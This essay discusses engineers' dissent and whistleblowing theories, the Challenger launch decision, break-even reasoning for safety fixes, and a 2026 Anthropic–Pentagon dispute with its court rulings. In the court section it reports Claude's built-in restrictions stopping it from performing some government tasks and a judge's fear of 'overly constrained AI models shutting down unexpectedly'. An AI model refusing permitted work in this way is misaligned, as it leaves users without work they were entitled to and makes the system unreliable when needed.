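The fatigue specialist can refuse to sign a statement that the joint is safe even if she has not proved that it is dangerous. The company may then ask another engineer to sign, and being right about the joint does not give the specialist the authority to prevent that.

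### When an engineer should go public

Whistleblowing usually means taking an objection outside the organisation without its permission. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that people often treat it as something that needs justifying, and asks when it might be permissible or even a duty. The business ethicist Richard De George gave an answer that The Ethics Centre describes as the standard framework in business ethics. He held that an employee may go public if:

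- the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- she has reported the danger to her immediate superior; and
- her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

Going public becomes a duty if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure will lead to the necessary change. The chance of success must be worth the risk to her.

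These conditions mostly test the quality of the warning, so they are also useful to the people who receive it. De George required convincing documents only for a duty to go public, although a poorly supported accusation can do harm even when nobody was obliged to make it. He also assumed that the employee has time to work through the company's channels, but an engineer who learns of a danger the evening before a launch does not have that time.

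Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* summarises the "standard theory" of whistleblowing as a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so with little sacrifice. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1996 that this kind of theory fits real cases badly, because whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking out and seldom prevent the harm. Some also expose wrongdoing that threatens nobody's safety.

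Davis's alternative, the complicity theory, derives the whistleblower's duty "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in *Whistleblowing*, from an Oxford University Press engineering ethics textbook. Under this theory, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Davis added that these beliefs must be justified and true.

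Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the famous cases. For instance, serious personal harm to a whistleblower is consistent with De George's theory, since he made the duty to blow the whistle depend on whether success was worth the risk.

If an engineer signed a safety assessment that she now knows is wrong, but expects everyone to ignore her, De George would allow her to speak and Davis would require it. Davis's theory explains well why engineers care so much about what they sign. It is less help to a manager who must decide whether to believe them. Before the facts are known, he can check whether the documents would convince an impartial reader, but not whether the engineers' belief is true.

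The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, tells its members to put public safety first. *Whistle-blowing and morality* notes that writers on engineering ethics typically rank this duty above the duty to an employer. The society's Board of Ethical Review applies the code to short, anonymous cases, and four of them show where it draws the line:

- In 1965 the board considered engineers who believed that a machine was unsafe. It held that they could ethically refuse to work on it, and recognised that they would probably lose their jobs.
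- In 1982 an engineer at a defence company objected to a subcontractor's excessive costs and delays, and his managers rejected his reports. The board held that he had a right to pursue the matter as a question of conscience but no duty to, because nobody was in danger.
- In 1988 a city engineer warned her superior and some council members that the sewage works could overflow. The board held that this was not enough, and that she should have told the state authorities.
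- In 1989 a structural engineer was inspecting a block of flats when the owner told him, in confidence, about dangerous electrical and mechanical faults. The board held that he should have reported them to the public authorities, even though they were outside his field.

In the 1989 opinion, the structural engineer could not judge how bad the wiring was, but he could pass the information to somebody who could. Disclosure therefore requires less expertise than redesign. The board's cases help less when experts disagree about whether a danger exists, because the board usually takes the facts as given.

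### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held a teleconference with NASA about the next morning's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C), and cold rubber closes a gap more slowly. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past a seal on that flight. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

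NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol's engineers were proposing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch. Gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F, so the link with cold was not obvious. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. One of them, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

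Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that he and his colleagues had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, he said, the contractor had to show that it was safe. This reversal mattered because the evidence was too weak to prove that the launch was either safe or unsafe.

People still dispute how weak the engineers' case against launching Challenger was. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. They never showed damage against temperature for every flight, and he thought a single chart of this would have made the danger plain. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood both the argument and the data. His chart mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and it combined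 different kinds of damage, although the engineers were worried mainly about gas getting past the seals. The engineers also lacked some of the data he expected them to plot. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but he knew better than Tufte what information the engineers had.

The commission later counted 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, of which four had O-ring damage, and all three colder launches had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest of the 24 launches would all be among the seven with damage is:

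7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 = 0.017, or 1.7 per cent

That is a good reason to suspect the cold. It isn't proof, partly because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results, and none of these launches shows what happens at 29°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had followed their usual rules that evening. The managers expected quantitative evidence, and by that standard people on both sides of the call saw gaps in the engineers' case. The deeper problem was that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years, because every flight with damaged O-rings had returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and it resembles the drift that Rasmussen described.

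Vaughan's account makes the managers easier to understand, but it also shows why they needed a different standard of proof. Asking for solid numbers is sensible when an engineer wants to change a design that works. But the Thiokol engineers wanted only to wait for warmer weather, and they were worried about losing a shuttle and its crew. Their evidence was good enough to justify a minor, reversible delay.

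Mulloy had a better point about the 53°F limit. It would have restricted winter launches for years if applied to every later flight, based on a few damaged seals. The engineers could have separated the two requests by asking NASA to postpone this launch and then test cold O-rings before setting a permanent limit. It is impossible to know whether that would have changed the decision.

### How likely the danger has to be

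A break-even calculation can show how much proof a remedy needs. Suppose a fix costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $2.6 billion. That loss might consist of 150 deaths at $14.2 million each, the official US value of a statistical life, plus about $470 million for the aircraft, legal claims and a grounded fleet. If p is the chance of the loss without the fix, the fix is worth making when:

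p × $2,600 million > $50 million

p > 50 ÷ 2,600 = 1.9 per cent

If the fix would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 3.8 per cent.

An objector therefore doesn't have to show that the loss is likely, or even that she is probably right. Suppose her managers think there is a 1-in-10 chance that she has found a real flaw, and a 1-in-4 chance that such a flaw would cause the loss. The chance of a loss from this flaw is then 2.5 per cent, so they should pay for a fully effective fix even though they think she is probably mistaken.

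The same arithmetic can also show that an objection isn't worth acting on. In the earlier example of 1,000 overruled objections, 5 per cent concerned real dangers, each with a 1-in-10 chance of causing a crash. The average objection therefore represented a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash, or an expected loss of $13 million. Spending $50 million to address each one would waste money that could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

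But suppose a $2 million investigation could reliably identify the real dangers. Fixing each one would prevent an expected loss of $260 million, for a net gain of $210 million after the cost of the fix. Since only one objection in 20 concerns a real danger, the average gain is $10.5 million per objection, or $8.5 million after paying for the investigation. Managers may therefore be able to justify investigating every objection, even if they can't justify redesigning the aircraft each time.

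Nobody can measure p precisely, but it is often easier to judge whether it is above or below 2 per cent than to estimate its exact value. Fixed limits, such as the ban on catastrophic single failures, still apply whatever the result of the calculation.

### Two aviation disputes

The FAA specialists who objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cable were acting within their expertise, and a list of feasible changes and their costs could have changed minds on either side. A severed cable might destroy an aircraft, whereas a redesign would cost money and take time. The specialists' evidence therefore supported a redesign, or the temporary exemption that Collins suggested.

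The FAA's early resistance to long overwater flights by twin-engine airliners depended on the factual claim that two engines were not reliable enough. The 60-minute limit was a reasonable precaution while there was little reliability data, but keeping it after airlines had recorded so few engine shutdowns would have been an overreach.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the comparison with Boeing

In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic objected to what the Pentagon, its customer, might do with its AI model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of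 Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

In an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Jo Ling Kent of CBS News pointed out that Boeing builds military aircraft but "doesn't tell the U.S. military what to do with that aircraft" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Amodei replied that aircraft have been around for a long time and a general has a fairly good idea of how they work, whereas AI is new and changing much faster. Kent asked how the government could ever catch up if that pace continued. Amodei answered that it had to catch up only once, on a few important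 issues.

Airline pilots knew how aircraft worked in general, but most had never heard of MCAS before the first 737 MAX crash. A customer's unfamiliarity with a product is a good reason for the maker to explain its limits and help test it, but a weaker reason to decide how the customer may use it.

Kent's comparison also leaves out that aircraft makers tell their customers what an aircraft can't safely do, by setting maximum speeds, weights and loads. flyingpenguin's *DisInfo 101*, a polemical blog post, goes too far in calling the comparison entirely wrong. Aircraft makers don't normally choose the military's targets or missions. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about what its AI couldn't safely do, while its objection to surveillance was mostly about which missions were acceptable.

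### Reliability, values and authority

Amodei told CBS News that current AI systems were "nowhere near reliable enough to make fully autonomous weapons". He feared that they would shoot civilians or American troops, a severe and irreversible harm. This is a factual claim, and Anthropic was well placed to make it about Claude because it based the claim on its own training and testing of the model. Hegseth had also called the company's concerns "understandable".

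Amodei also described what might change his mind. He was not categorically against such weapons, and said Anthropic had offered to help develop prototypes in a controlled setting, but in the interview he named no error rate at which Claude would be ready. Anthropic might measure that a model picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attempts. It would have no special expertise in judging whether that rate was acceptable in a particular battle, where human soldiers also make mistakes and a slower weapon might lead to more deaths. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor either, so a restriction based on reliability should come with a test for lifting it.

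His second worry about autonomous weapons was oversight. If one person could command 10 million drones, he said, there would be no soldiers in between to refuse a bad order. More accurate weapons would not resolve this objection, because it is about how much power one person should have. Engineers have no more right than other citizens to settle that question.

The objection to mass surveillance also includes a factual claim. Amodei said that the government could legally buy data about Americans from private firms, and that AI now made it possible to analyse the data in bulk. Anthropic's expertise covers what its model can do with such data. Whether the government should do something lawful that Congress may never have foreseen is a question of values.

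The Pentagon replied that federal law already prevented mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. It said it wasn't interested in either use. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, added that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic said the offer included wording that would let the Pentagon ignore the limits.

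If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the two restrictions would have had little effect on it in the short run. It objected to the principle. Michael said the military would never promise a company in writing that it would not be able to defend itself, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the same case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he was concerned about the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a technology the forces depend on.

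The evidence on how close Anthropic came to claiming a veto is disputed. Declining to sell a product for two purposes is not a veto if the customer can go elsewhere, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. That arrangement would be much closer to a veto, because a commander might need an answer in minutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. It also found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

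The two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Amodei said that a private company and the Pentagon should not settle these questions between themselves in the long term, and that Congress needed to act. In the meantime, he would keep both restrictions. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

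If the Pentagon found Anthropic's terms unacceptable, replacing Claude was a proportionate response, and Amodei said he would have respected that decision. Forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work, went much further than was needed to protect military systems.

### What the courts have decided

Hegseth made the formal designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the other the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. This difference in wording helps explain how the company could win one case and lose the other.

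On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

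On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. They also cited a dispute over its use in a military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

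Lin had interpreted the same two events differently. The refusals she considered came from a commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

Both sides also relied on AI's unpredictability. Amodei gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Claude. Both inferences are reasonable, but the second applies to every company's models.

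The appeals judges disagreed mainly about whether the law requires bad intent. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses open contract terms with hostile acts. On CCIA's reading, a supplier that states its limits in advance could face the same treatment as one that hides a flaw.

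Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected them to agree, because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the request was still pending and the September ruling stood.
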